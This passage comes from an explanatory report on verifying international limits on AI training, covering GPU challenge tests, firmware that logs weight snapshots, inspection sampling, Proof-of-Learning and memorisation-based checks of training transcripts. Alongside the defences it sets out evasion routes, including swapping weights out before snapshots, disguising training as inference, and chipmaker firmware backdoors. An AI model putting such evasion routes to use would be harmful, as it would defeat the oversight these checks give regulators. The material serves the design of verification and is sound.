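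For that reason the third test uses matrix multiplication, which accounts for over 90 per cent of a language model's floating-point operations, according to work that Monfared and colleagues cite. The H100 multiplied square matrices with 32,768 rows. Each multiplication takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, or 0.07 seconds at Shavit's rate. The challenger can check that A × B = C without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random vector r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 11,000 times fewer operations. One check can miss a wrong answer by chance, so Monfared and colleagues used five. Larger language models running at the same time delayed the answers more.

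The fourth test concerns memory. The challenger fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes with random data and, at unpredictable moments up to two minutes apart, asks for a hash that depends on it. If the data is still in the GPU's memory, the answer comes quickly. If the owner has moved it to the host computer to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. Across 550 measurements, the difference in response time was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect even over a network. Loading a model with 72 billion weights pushed part of the challenge data out of the GPU's memory and caused a detectable delay.

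| Test | What the chip does | Main burden on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Searches for an input by trial and error | Continuous power use and slower work |
| Repeated squaring | Calculates long chains step by step | Continuous power use and slower work |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores | High power use |
| Memory test | Hashes data that must stay in GPU memory | 60 GB of memory on an H100 |

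Over ten-minute periods with language models running, the three computing tests all raised power use noticeably, while the memory test had a negligible effect on power and speed.

None of the tests measures how many operations a chip performed. They show that something was competing for the chip at a particular moment, and the workloads in the experiments were language models producing text, not training runs. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds for how late an answer must be to count as suspicious, and report no rates of false alarms or missed detections. They describe their measurements as aids to inference, not as proof.

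Tests that have a chip solve puzzles at full capacity make most sense for chips that the owner has declared idle. They leave little capacity for secret training, and the owner loses only electricity. On a chip with legitimate work to do, they use capacity that the customer is paying for.

A prover could also avoid a late answer from a busy chip by having another chip answer. Monfared and colleagues use tiny differences in rounding to identify the model of GPU, but not the individual chip, and they acknowledge that an identical GPU could stand in. The stand-in can't train while it solves the puzzles, so the prover gains nothing in total unless the verifier has overlooked that chip, in which case the prover could simply have trained on it.

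The memory test has a more serious weakness against a large cluster, because it leaves each H100 with 20 gigabytes of free memory and nearly all of its computing power. Ten thousand of these chips would have 200 terabytes free, enough to hold GPT-3's weights more than 500 times over. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone, and it slows down when the model is split into small pieces, but the prover could answer every memory challenge on time and still have room for a very large run.

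## Logging weight snapshots with attested firmware

Shavit's 2023 proposal has firmware occasionally copy the contents of a chip's memory. A chip in a training run always holds the current values of its own weight shard, so these copies are evidence about the run. They can help identify which model the chip was working on, which is hard to do from operation counts and timing tests.

### What the firmware does

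A snapshot takes five steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop what it is doing, and briefly freezes the chip.
2. The chip sends a copy of its weight shard to the host computer, which saves it in long-term storage that the owner controls.
3. The firmware hashes the same region of memory, using a hash function that is public and agreed in advance.
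4. The firmware writes the hash to non-volatile memory on the chip, which keeps its contents without power and which only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash with its secret key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
5. The chip resumes work. If it sent the hash to a server, it waits for an acknowledgement first.

The owner keeps the weight shards, which are large and secret. A shard can take up much of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, while its SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes. The verifier can later ask for the shard that matches the hash, and an owner that has edited or deleted its copy will be unable to supply it.

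Storing hashes on the chip suits a data centre with no outside connection, but the verifier then needs access to the chip to read them. Sending the hashes to a server gives the verifier its own record immediately. The chip has to wait for the server's acknowledgement before it continues, because the owner could otherwise block the message and carry on training. This also means that a broken network link stops the chip, which an operator of thousands of chips would dislike.

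Some chips lack the hardware to attest their own firmware. For those, Shavit suggests permanently joining the chip to a host CPU that can, and letting the CPU run the logging.

### Why the timing must be random

If the chip took a snapshot at noon every tenth day, the owner could move the real weights out of memory shortly before noon, load a decoy, and swap the real weights back afterwards. Verma and Drean measured a transfer speed of 55.7 gigabytes a second between CPU and GPU on a B300. At that speed, moving 80 gigabytes takes about 1.4 seconds, so the swaps would take a few seconds every ten days.

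Shavit therefore has the firmware take a snapshot with a tiny probability at every clock cycle. In his worked figures, each chip averages 0.1 snapshots per day, or one every ten days. For a chip running at two billion cycles a second, the probability is about one in 1.7 quadrillion per cycle. The snapshots follow a Poisson distribution, so a chip that logged its memory a minute ago is as likely to do so in the next hour as one that last did so three weeks ago.

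The drawback is that the owner can't schedule the interruptions either. The chips in a large run work in step, so when one freezes the others may have to wait. At 0.1 snapshots a day each, the 10,000 chips of the prohibited cluster in the earlier example would take 1,000 snapshots a day, or one every 86 seconds. If each stops the whole run for 1.4 seconds, the loss is under 2 per cent. Confidential computing slows transfers, so with it the same copy would take 7 to 20 seconds and snapshots would use up 8 to 23 per cent of the run. These figures are pessimistic, because weights fill only part of the memory during training. Still, Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 per cent overhead far more readily than 20 per cent, and he wants snapshots to be as rare as the inspection scheme allows.

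He also considers having a central server trigger the snapshots, which would allow fewer snapshots. But the trigger has to travel through the owner's network, and the owner could delay it while swapping the weights.

### What attestation contributes

An empty log could mean that a chip did no training or that its firmware doesn't log. Attestation can distinguish the two by showing whether the chip was running the logging firmware. Secure boot and anti-rollback protection would prevent the chip from running firmware that doesn't log, provided that the chipmaker stopped signing such versions.

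To stop owners from putting off the update until just before an inspection, Shavit wants chips to attest at an earlier date that they have installed it. An owner could still restart the chip with other firmware between two attestations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests two ways to show that a chip has stayed on. The chip's system software can keep a secure record of the time since boot, or the verifier can send the chip an encrypted password at boot and ask for it back later. The chip holds the password in memory, which a restart would wipe.

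If all this works, the verifier can believe a sentence like this:

*Since it booted on 1 March, this chip has run firmware that logs its memory at random moments, and these are the hashes it logged.*

That sentence describes the chip's memory, so an ordinary boot report cannot support it. Shavit does not rely on the sentence alone, because an owner with unlimited physical access may be able to defeat the chip's protections. He also has inspectors examine a random sample of chips in person, which requires working out how large the sample must be.

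### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's answer, his Equation 1, is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

The symbols mean:

- s: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p: the probability of catching a prohibited run
- H: the number of operations above which a run counts as large
- a: the number of operations one chip can perform in a day
- T: the length of the run in days
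- C: the number of chips the prover owns
- f: the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- Tm: the length of a monitoring period in days, which is also the longest the verifier is willing to wait after a run ends before catching it
- e: the constant 2.718...

A run of H operations over T days needs at least H/(aT) chips. Dividing by C gives the chance that a chip picked at random took part. The chance that such a chip logged at least one snapshot during a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying the two gives x, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The chance that s inspections all find nothing is (1 − x)^s, and the verifier wants that to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives s. The factor Tm/T in the formula accounts for long runs, which face several rounds of inspection.

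Google trained the language model PaLM with 2.56 × 10^24 operations, or about 29,600 H100-days. Suppose the prover owns 100,000 H100s, the run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, and the verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of success.

- Chips in the run: 29,600 / 30 = 987
- Chance that a random chip took part: 987 / 100,000 = 0.00987
- Chance that it logged a snapshot: 1 − e^(−3) = 0.950
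- Chance that one inspection succeeds: 0.00987 × 0.950 = 0.00938
- Inspections needed: log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00938) = 244.4

The verifier has to inspect 245 chips a month, or just under 3,000 a year, which is about 3 per cent of the stockpile. A 99 per cent chance of success would require 489 inspections a month. Logging less often would interrupt the chips' owner less but require more inspections. If the chips logged only a tenth as often, most participating chips would have no snapshot at the end of the month, and the verifier would need 900 inspections instead of 245.

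The sample shrinks quickly as runs get larger. These annual totals from Shavit's table use the same 30 days, snapshot rate and 90 per cent target. Chinchilla was DeepMind's 2022 language model, and the last two rows are projections for larger models of the same kind.

| Model | Operations | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
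| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Checking runs the size of GPT-3 would mean inspecting nearly a quarter of the chips every year, which is hardly a sample.

Under Shavit's definition of H, snapshots from the first H operations of a run cannot prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped there and complied with the rule. Only later snapshots can, so the guarantee covers runs of at least 2H. In the example, with the threshold set at PaLM's size, 245 inspections a month would catch a run twice that size. To catch runs of PaLM's size, the verifier would have to halve H, which doubles the sample to 490.

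### Two problems with the printed figures

The paper's table does not quite follow its equation, because the entries match a simpler version that replaces log(1 − x) with −x. The two versions are nearly identical when x is small, as in the PaLM example, but they diverge when the prover has few chips and most of them would have to take part. For a PaLM-sized run and 1,000 chips, the table gives 29 inspections a year, while the equation with a 30-day run gives 10. For the 280-billion-weight Chinchilla and 1,000 chips, the table gives 7, but finishing that run in 30 days would take more than 3,800 chips, so the equation has no answer. The error is on the safe side, since it leads to too many inspections.

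In the simpler version, the length of the run cancels out, and the sample depends only on the prover's total computing capacity divided by the size of the run.

The other problem is in the appendix that derives the equation, where the final inequality is the reverse of the one in the main text and s is *at most* the expression on the right. One can read this as an upper limit on the number of inspections the verifier will ever need, because chips in a long run are more likely to hold a snapshot than the calculation assumes. A verifier choosing a sample size should use the version in the main text, because with fewer inspections than that it has no assurance of reaching p.

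### Whether the prover can dodge the sample

The prover can spread a run over fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is then less likely to pick one of those chips, but the verifier makes more rounds of inspection. If the PaLM run took 300 days on 99 chips, the verifier would make ten monthly rounds of 245 inspections and would still have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. Shavit calculated that for runs up to 100 times longer, the chance of detection never fell by 5 per cent or more.

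A prover who instead uses many chips for a short time, hoping that most will stop before logging anything, is easier to catch. The total chip time stays the same, so the run leaves the same number of snapshots on average, but they are spread over more chips. If all 100,000 chips did the PaLM run in about seven hours, only 3 per cent of them would log a snapshot, yet 245 inspections would find at least one such chip with a probability above 99.9 per cent. Shavit proves that this holds in general.

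Both calculations assume that the verifier samples from a complete list of the prover's chips and that each inspected chip has kept an accurate log.

### How many inspectors the world would need

If several companies each lend a few chips to one training run, an audit of any one company is likely to miss it. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chip owners as a single prover, which requires many more inspections.

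He estimates how many inspections it would take to catch a training run of about 10^25 operations. He assumes ten million AI chips worldwide, more than five times the 2022 stock, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching such a run anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90 per cent probability, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

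Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least a thousand chips a year, or about four per working day, especially if owners bring the chips to a central site. He does not base this estimate on a trial. If an inspector could check only 250 a year, the world would need over 900 inspectors.

The estimate needs updating for larger runs and more chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that training compute for leading systems doubles about every six months. Extrapolating this trend for eight doublings from PaLM in 2022, a leading run in 2026 would use about 6.6 × 10^26 operations. There is no official register of the world's AI chips, so the table below uses three possible totals, in H100 equivalents. Shavit's ten million faster chips correspond to the middle row. The other assumptions are his, and the results are rounded up.

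| World stock, in H100 equivalents | Inspectors for H = 10^25 | Inspectors for H = 10^26 | Inspectors for H = 6.6 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 77 | 8 | 2 |
| 30 million | 230 | 23 | 4 |
| 100 million | 765 | 77 | 12 |

A small office could do the checks if they covered only the very largest runs. The work increases if the threshold stays fixed, as the EU's is at 10^25 operations, while the number of chips keeps growing. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, to keep catching models of the same ability, would add still more work. Shavit accepts this and hopes that the runs of greatest concern will be those near the frontier, which will still take little work to catch.

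### Finding the weights in memory

The arithmetic assumes that the firmware can find the weights. But the weights are unlabeled and share the chip's memory with gradients, data and intermediate results.

Shavit's less intrusive solution is to check afterwards which memory regions held the weights. The chip logs the regions that the owner says contain them and a copy of the compiled program it was running. The verifier can later match that program to source code from the owner and analyse how it allocates memory. Common tools such as PyTorch could make this easier by arranging memory so that it is simple to check. But the source code is a trade secret, so the parties would need a way to do the matching without showing the code to the verifier.

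In the more intrusive solution, a server that the verifier trusts checks before training that the program stores its weights in a stated region, then signs the program. The firmware runs only signed programs. Shavit compares this to the approval of iPhone apps. A developer would need permission for every change to its chip-level training code, including urgent fixes to a failing run.

Monitoring the traffic in and out of a cluster would not be enough to identify the weights. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, system software cannot simply assume that what enters a cluster is training data and what leaves it is the trained weights. The paper does note that the weights are involved in communication between chips during training and are the cluster's main output at the end, so communication might at least help to locate them.

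### Telling training from other work

Shavit thinks it is even harder to distinguish training from other heavy computing. A chip simulating the climate has no weights to log, and its owner would object to a demand for training records. But if owners could avoid logging just by declaring a job to be climate modelling, they could hide any training run.

He suggests that compilers for other kinds of software could sign their output, so that the firmware recognises it as exempt. Alternatively, every chip could save snapshots of memory and code whatever it is running, and the verifier could sort them later. Inference is easy to handle because a chip running a finished model has that model's weights in memory, and the verifier can check them much as it would check weights from training.

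Rahman and Tajdari have since built a classifier that recognises training from ordinary chip readings. They also tested it on 20 families of disguise, each time training it on 19 families and testing it on the one left out. Its accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent, or 95.2 per cent excluding disguises whose designers had studied the classifier. It fell below 90 per cent on five families.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured an H200's power use with a current probe clamped around its power cables, rather than relying on the chip's own readings. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The hardest disguise to detect mixed LoRA training with ordinary inference. A detector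 that had not been trained on that disguise caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the short dip in power during weight updates raised this to at least 98 per cent. All the recordings came from one GPU, and a verifier would have to install and guard its own probe at every site.

If snapshot firmware misclassifies a weather simulation as training, the chip loses a second or two taking an unnecessary snapshot. The opposite error is more serious because no snapshot is taken, so the evidence of training is never recorded. Firmware could therefore log every ambiguous workload, even if the resulting false alarm rate would be too high to use the classifications to accuse anyone.

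Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a determined state could still cheat by accepting a tolerable slowdown of about 20 per cent to make training resemble inference. They also mention that training changes the weights repeatedly while inference does not, a signal that would suit firmware that already reads memory. They estimate that this method would take up to three years to develop, but say it is unclear how to implement it or how reliable it would be.

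### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has built recognition of a specific workload into a product before. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limit that roughly halved its Ethereum mining speed, because miners had been buying up cards meant for gamers. The driver looked for signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm, and NVIDIA said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop anyone removing the limit. Shavit cites this limit as similar to the mechanism he needs.

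In March, NVIDIA released a developer driver that omitted the limit by mistake. It reinstated the limit in an update that spring, but owners of the original cards could keep using the faulty driver. In 2022, new mining software restored full speed on limited cards.

Ethereum mining was an easy case compared with AI training. It used a single, publicly documented algorithm, while training comes in many forms that developers change constantly. The people trying to evade the mining limit were miners and hobbyists, not government hacking groups. The faulty driver also shows how much depends on the chipmaker's signature, since one signed release without the logging function could undo the scheme on every chip that accepts it.

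### Chips outside the scheme

Some chips will have to go without logging until the recognition problem is solved. Shavit would also like to exempt chips used for teaching and small-scale research, where compliance would be too burdensome. The verifier could then press owners to bring a growing share of their chips into the scheme.

The exempt share of chips has to be small, because even 5 per cent of the chips in a country with a million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 23 days at full speed.

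One safeguard is to limit how exempt chips connect to each other, so that they are of little use for a large run. Shavit mentions this but leaves open how a verifier would confirm the layout afterwards. Scher and Thiergart would arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and links to the outside that can carry text but are too slow for gradients. Inspectors and cameras could check the cabling without seeing any code, and they think this could be in place within one to two years. However, developers are learning to train over slow links, which weakens this safeguard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model, across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

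### If the firmware's author helps the prover

Chipmakers write the firmware, and Shavit raises the possibility that one could work with the prover to include a back door that switches the logging off. Attestation would not expose this, because the chipmaker would have published the hash of the doctored firmware, and the chip would measure that firmware correctly and report a matching hash.

The verifier could ask to read the source code and compile it to check that the result has the attested hash. That would rule out hidden code, but not a flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake, such as a snapshot routine that reads the wrong region under a special memory setting. Shavit offers no solution and says only that confidence in the firmware may matter a great deal when the prover is a powerful state.

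### Later assessments

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years to design and put in place. A medium rating means that it needs some technical innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The estimate assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their ratings, which they made quickly. They also think logging is worth trying on existing chips, since even imperfect logs would supplement the data centre's own register.

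*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) is more cautious. It puts Shavit's scheme and the methods for checking training records in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. This doesn't really conflict with Scher and Thiergart's estimate, because they considered how long the work would take if governments made it a high priority, while the survey rates what exists. Three years after Shavit's paper, the idea still didn't qualify for a higher category. The survey also repeats the CNAS estimate that on-chip mechanisms would need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to spread widely enough. Logging firmware will therefore run on only a minority of chips in its first years, unless older chips can receive it as an update.

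*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an alternative that relies less on sampling. System software on the chips would issue certificates about the work they do. If the verifier knows how many chips there are, and the prover claims that they ran almost continuously, the prover can account for all that capacity only by disclosing every certificate. Chips could also submit certificates periodically and lose some functions if they receive no confirmation. But the system software still has to work out what a job is before it can certify it, so recognising training and finding the weights remain difficult.

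## Matching logged weights to a training transcript

The hashes in a chip's log commit the prover to particular weight shards, but a shard is only a list of numbers. It contains no record of how many operations produced it or what data the model trained on, and, as Shavit points out, the verifier wouldn't know how many other shards the model has.

The shard is still good evidence, because training is almost deterministic. If a developer trains twice from the same starting weights, with the same settings and the same data in the same order, the two runs stay close for a while and differ only because of tiny rounding errors. An unrelated run will practically never arrive at the same shard by chance, because a shard with a million weights could take 2^1,000,000 values even if each weight were a single bit.

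The verifier therefore asks the prover for the history behind each logged shard, which Shavit calls the training transcript. It consists of the hyperparameters, the random seed, the data batches in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the full weights that the prover saved during training. The verifier could use a genuine transcript to calculate the number of operations, search the data, read the hyperparameters and test the final weights on benchmarks.

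The hard part is telling a genuine transcript from an invented one. The verifier could repeat the whole run and compare the results, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this for every run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The repeated run would also drift from the original as rounding errors built up. A dishonest prover might offer a false history that fits the shard. In Shavit's simplest example, the prover claims that the shard is the random starting point, before any training.

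### Proof-of-Learning

The usual starting point is the protocol in *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). It was designed for a different problem, in which someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, and the real owner must prove otherwise. The thief has the final weights, but only the owner has the checkpoints from the months of training before that.

In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves a checkpoint every k gradient steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and the hyperparameters. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can publish it with a timestamp. The data can stay private until the verifier asks for it.

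The verifier first checks the starting weights with a statistical test that compares each layer's weights with the random distribution the trainer says it used. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the small image network ResNet-20 failed this test after seven training steps on average, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. At that point both were barely better than guessing, so a trainer can't easily pass off a trained model as a random start. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

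The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. In every pass over the data, it picks the Q largest jumps, because honest training tends to move in small steps and shortcuts tend to produce big ones. It loads the checkpoint before each of those jumps, repeats the k steps with the recorded data, and accepts the segment if:

distance(recomputed weights, reported weights) ≤ δ

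The tolerance δ must be larger than the error that arises when training is honestly repeated and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models.

### How much error and how much work

Jia and colleagues measured the error by training ResNet-20 for 200 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided each error by the distance between two independently trained models, so a value near 1 means the copy is about as far from the original as an unrelated model would be.

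Repeating the run one step at a time, starting each step from a saved checkpoint, gave a largest error of about 0.001, while repeating the whole run from the same initial weights and with the same batches gave 0.955. The software's deterministic mode reduced the whole-run error to 0.569, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. If each step adds independent noise, the uncertainty about the final weights provably grows in proportion to the number of steps. A verifier therefore has to check short segments, not just the final weights.

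One checkpoint per pass over the data kept the error well below 1. Developers commonly save that many anyway, so the protocol need not add any storage. But infrequent checkpoints make checking expensive. If one pass takes S steps, the verifier repeats this share of the run:

share repeated = Q × k / S

In the ResNet-20 experiment, each pass over the data took 390 steps, so S was 390. If the trainer saves one checkpoint per pass, k, the number of steps between checkpoints, is also 390, and a verifier who checks even one segment per pass must repeat the whole run. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 12 steps, checking one segment per pass repeats only 3 per cent of the run, but the trainer has to keep 6,500 checkpoints instead of 200. For a model of GPT-3's size, each checkpoint would take 350 gigabytes, and 6,500 of them would take 2.3 petabytes.

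A verifier that repeats only part of a training run may still need to see nearly all the data. ResNet-20 was trained for 200 passes through its dataset. If the verifier repeats a different 3 per cent of each pass, it needs 99.8 per cent of the images, according to Jia and colleagues' formula. For a large language model trained on its text only once, the verifier would need about 3 per cent of the text.

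Later papers presented false proofs that passed the original checks. Shavit describes the research so far as heuristic and does not adopt the protocol unchanged.

### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

Shavit's problem is also harder than the one Jia and colleagues set out to solve. Their adversary has the final weights and wants to fake a history for less than the cost of training. Shavit's adversary carried out the real run, so it has the true transcript. It may also be willing to spend more on hiding what it did than it spent on the run. For example, a state that wants a prohibited model might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run.

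He calls the stricter requirement Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A protocol consists of rules for how the prover trains and reports, and a test that the verifier applies to the reported transcript. The definition has these parts:

- The test accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- A spoof is a transcript that differs substantially from the true one, by at least δ₃ added or deleted data points, or by at least δ₄ in its hyperparameters.
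- The protocol is **J-efficient** if the test takes at most J units of computing time.
- It is **F-hard** if no method that takes less than F time can turn the true transcript into a spoof that the test accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂.

Suppose a protocol has J at 10^24 and F at 10^27. For the prohibited run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example, the verifier could check the transcript with 1 per cent of the compute used in training, while a prover would need ten times the training compute to fake it.

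If δ₂ is small, say 0.01, the last condition rules out only spoofs that pass more than 99 per cent of the time, so a spoof that passes nine times in ten would not count against the protocol. Choi and colleagues, in a paper that Shavit co-wrote, define the related problem of verifying training data and require the verifier to reject every feasible spoof with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Shavit presumably intended the same requirement.

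He leaves the search for a protocol that meets the definition to future work, and admits that one may be far off. The verifier has an advantage because the prover must hand over its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. Verifiers could build a private collection of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its detection methods secret.

Because the chip's log contains only a shard, a prover might try to invent a model that matches the shard and is false everywhere else. Shavit's intuition, which he does not prove, is that this would be about as hard as faking the whole transcript, as long as the shard covers more than one layer of the network. The invented layers would have to pass exactly the right numbers into the real ones throughout training, and would need a believable training history of their own.

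### Committing before training starts

Rules for the prover can make a false history much harder to construct. Shavit, for example, requires every run to start from weights that a public random number generator produces from a short seed. The verifier can regenerate these weights from the seed and compare them with the reported starting weights. This stops an operator from reporting one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended, because the later starting weights would not match any seed.

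He also suggests that the prover commit to its hyperparameters and data before training. The chip's firmware would log a hash of both, so the log would show that the commitment came before any snapshot. When it commits, the prover can't know what the weights will be at a random moment weeks later, so it can't choose a false dataset that would produce them.

Choi and colleagues tie the seed to the data itself. The prover hashes every data point, joins the hashes together with a number of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

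seed = H(H(first data point) || H(second data point) || ... || prover's number)

The seed then determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Because the prover contributes its own number, it can run several experiments on the same dataset. Choi and colleagues suggest that a Merkle tree may be the best way to build the seed, because the prover could then reveal only the data the verifier needs. The four files in the earlier Merkle tree example had a combined hash of 18. If the prover's number is 05, joining the two gives 1805, and the toy hash function (the remainder after dividing by 97) gives a seed of 59. Swapping the third file changed the combined hash to 21, which gives a seed of 68. With a real hash function, changing one bit of one data point gives an entirely different order, and the checkpoints from the real run will not fit it.

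This arrangement is hard to apply to reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own scored answers, which the prover can't hash before they exist. Shavit says it is not obvious how to extend the idea to reinforcement learning, and Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol. They do allow data to arrive in large blocks, with a new seed for each block before training on it.

This gap is awkward because Shavit wants a verifier to be able to check, among other things, the share of reinforcement learning. In principle, a prover could commit to the prompts, the scoring program and the seed, and the verifier could regenerate the answers from a checkpoint. But a rounding difference that changed one word in an answer could change every word after it.

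### A cluster that both sides trust

To re-run a segment, someone needs the prover's data, code and weights, and the prover will not give those to a rival government. Shavit's solution is a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The check would go as follows:

1. The prover saves a transcript of each run, along with everything that someone would need to repeat it.
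2. It reports the hashes that its chips logged. For each one, it also reports hashes of the matching transcript: the settings, every checkpoint and the sequence of data.
3. The verifier decides which chips to inspect in person and which segments of which transcripts to re-run.
4. The verifier gives the cluster the reported hashes, and the prover gives it the actual files. The cluster hashes the files and confirms that they match.
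5. The cluster loads the last checkpoint before a snapshot, repeats the gradient steps up to the snapshot, and cuts out the part of the result that corresponds to the logged shard. It accepts if this part is within a small distance ε of the shard.
6. The cluster outputs "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.
7. If the transcript passes, the cluster runs agreed programs to check the rule itself, for example by testing the final weights on a benchmark.

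In the fifth step, the cluster needs the shard as well as its hash, because a hash can't show that two sets of weights are close.

The verifier has to choose which segments to re-run without seeing the weights, so the prover may have to disclose how far apart its checkpoints are. The calculation is simple enough that the prover could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the distances are correct.

The verifier has to be sure that the cluster calculates correctly, and the prover has to be sure that nothing leaks from it. Shavit suggests that a neutral third party could run it, or that both sides could oversee it together. It would probably need one section for each type of chip that provers use. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order" and include it among the projects that governments would have to start early. A TEE could also hide the prover's data during the check,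 but both sides would then depend on the chip's keys staying secret.

The cluster would also have to be large. The prohibited run takes about 2,780 hours on 10,000 H100s. If the prover saved a checkpoint every hour, repeating one of these hour-long segments would take 10,000 chip-hours, or ten hours on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s. If a tenth of the segments are false, the verifier has to re-run 22 random segments for a 90 per cent chance of finding a false one, which would take the cluster about nine days. If only one segment in a hundred is false, the verifier has to re-run 230, which would take about 96 days.

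To reduce the verifier's work, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier could pick a segment and ask the prover to repeat it in the prover's own data centre, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick a shorter segment between the new checkpoints, and so on, until the remaining segment was small enough to check. The 1,000-chip cluster would take ten minutes to check a one-minute segment of the prohibited run. They leave the security of this approach to future work.

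The prover also has to keep its checkpoints until the verifier has finished, and each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. It needs a transcript for every run whose weights appear on an inspected chip, not only its large runs, because a weight shard from a student's experiment looks much like one from a frontier model. In the earlier PaLM example, that could mean finding transcripts for snapshots on most of the 245 chips inspected each month.

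### Testing what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues looked for tests that took little enough compute to apply to every segment, so that the verifier could re-run only the suspicious ones. Their problem, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data, is similar to Shavit's, except that the verifier doesn't have to confirm the hyperparameters.

Their tests rely on short-term memory. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on text it has never seen. They measure this with the loss, a number that shows how wrong the model's guesses are:

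memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on this passage

For example, if a model's average loss on unseen text is 3.0 and its loss on a passage is 2.8, the memorisation score is 0.2. If the transcript is true, the score for a passage should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it and then fade.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. On average, the memorisation score for each segment of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that segment. The pattern was clearer in the larger models, which is encouraging for work at frontier scale. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning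 rate is low.

They then wrote several kinds of false transcript and applied the tests, often using only 1 per cent of the data:

- **Invented checkpoints.** When they filled a gap in the transcript with checkpoints that no training had produced, the peaks were missing.
- **Two runs joined together.** The weights moved abnormally far at the join, and the model showed no memory of the earlier segments.
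- **Data that the model never saw.** They skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment while claiming to have used all of it. The test distinguished these segments from honest ones even at low levels of skipping.
- **Undeclared data.** The memorisation tests found nothing, because the verifier can't test passages that it doesn't know about.

The test for skipped data gives the verifier a number. It takes the unseen passages and finds the tenth of them whose memorisation scores rose least. It then counts how many of the passages in the declared training segment did as badly:

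share skipped ≤ share of declared passages that did as badly / share of unseen passages that did as badly

The denominator is about 10 per cent by construction. If 1 per cent of the declared passages did as badly, the prover skipped at most a tenth of the segment. If the prover had skipped half, about 5.5 per cent would do as badly, and the limit would rise to 55 per cent. A high limit does not prove cheating, so the verifier would re-run the segment to check.

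Undeclared data is the more serious problem for training rules, because it can contain what a rule prohibits and training on it takes operations that the transcript leaves out. Choi and colleagues added either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more data in the form of computer code (about 25 million tokens) to a single segment of the GPT-2 run. Both additions moved the weights further than usual between checkpoints, which pointed to the right segment, and re-running it confirmed the discrepancy. However, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The methods also can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger.

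To check 1 per cent of the data in every segment, the verifier needs about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original run. This assumes that running a model takes a third as much computation as training it, and excludes any re-running. For the prohibited run, the check would take about 15,000 H100-days, or 15 days on the 1,000-chip cluster.

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier is allowed to see the data and weights and will keep them secret, so tests between rivals would have to run inside a trusted cluster. They tested their methods only on language models. They do not claim that the methods are provably secure, and they expect others to find ways around them.

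### Getting identical results from different chips

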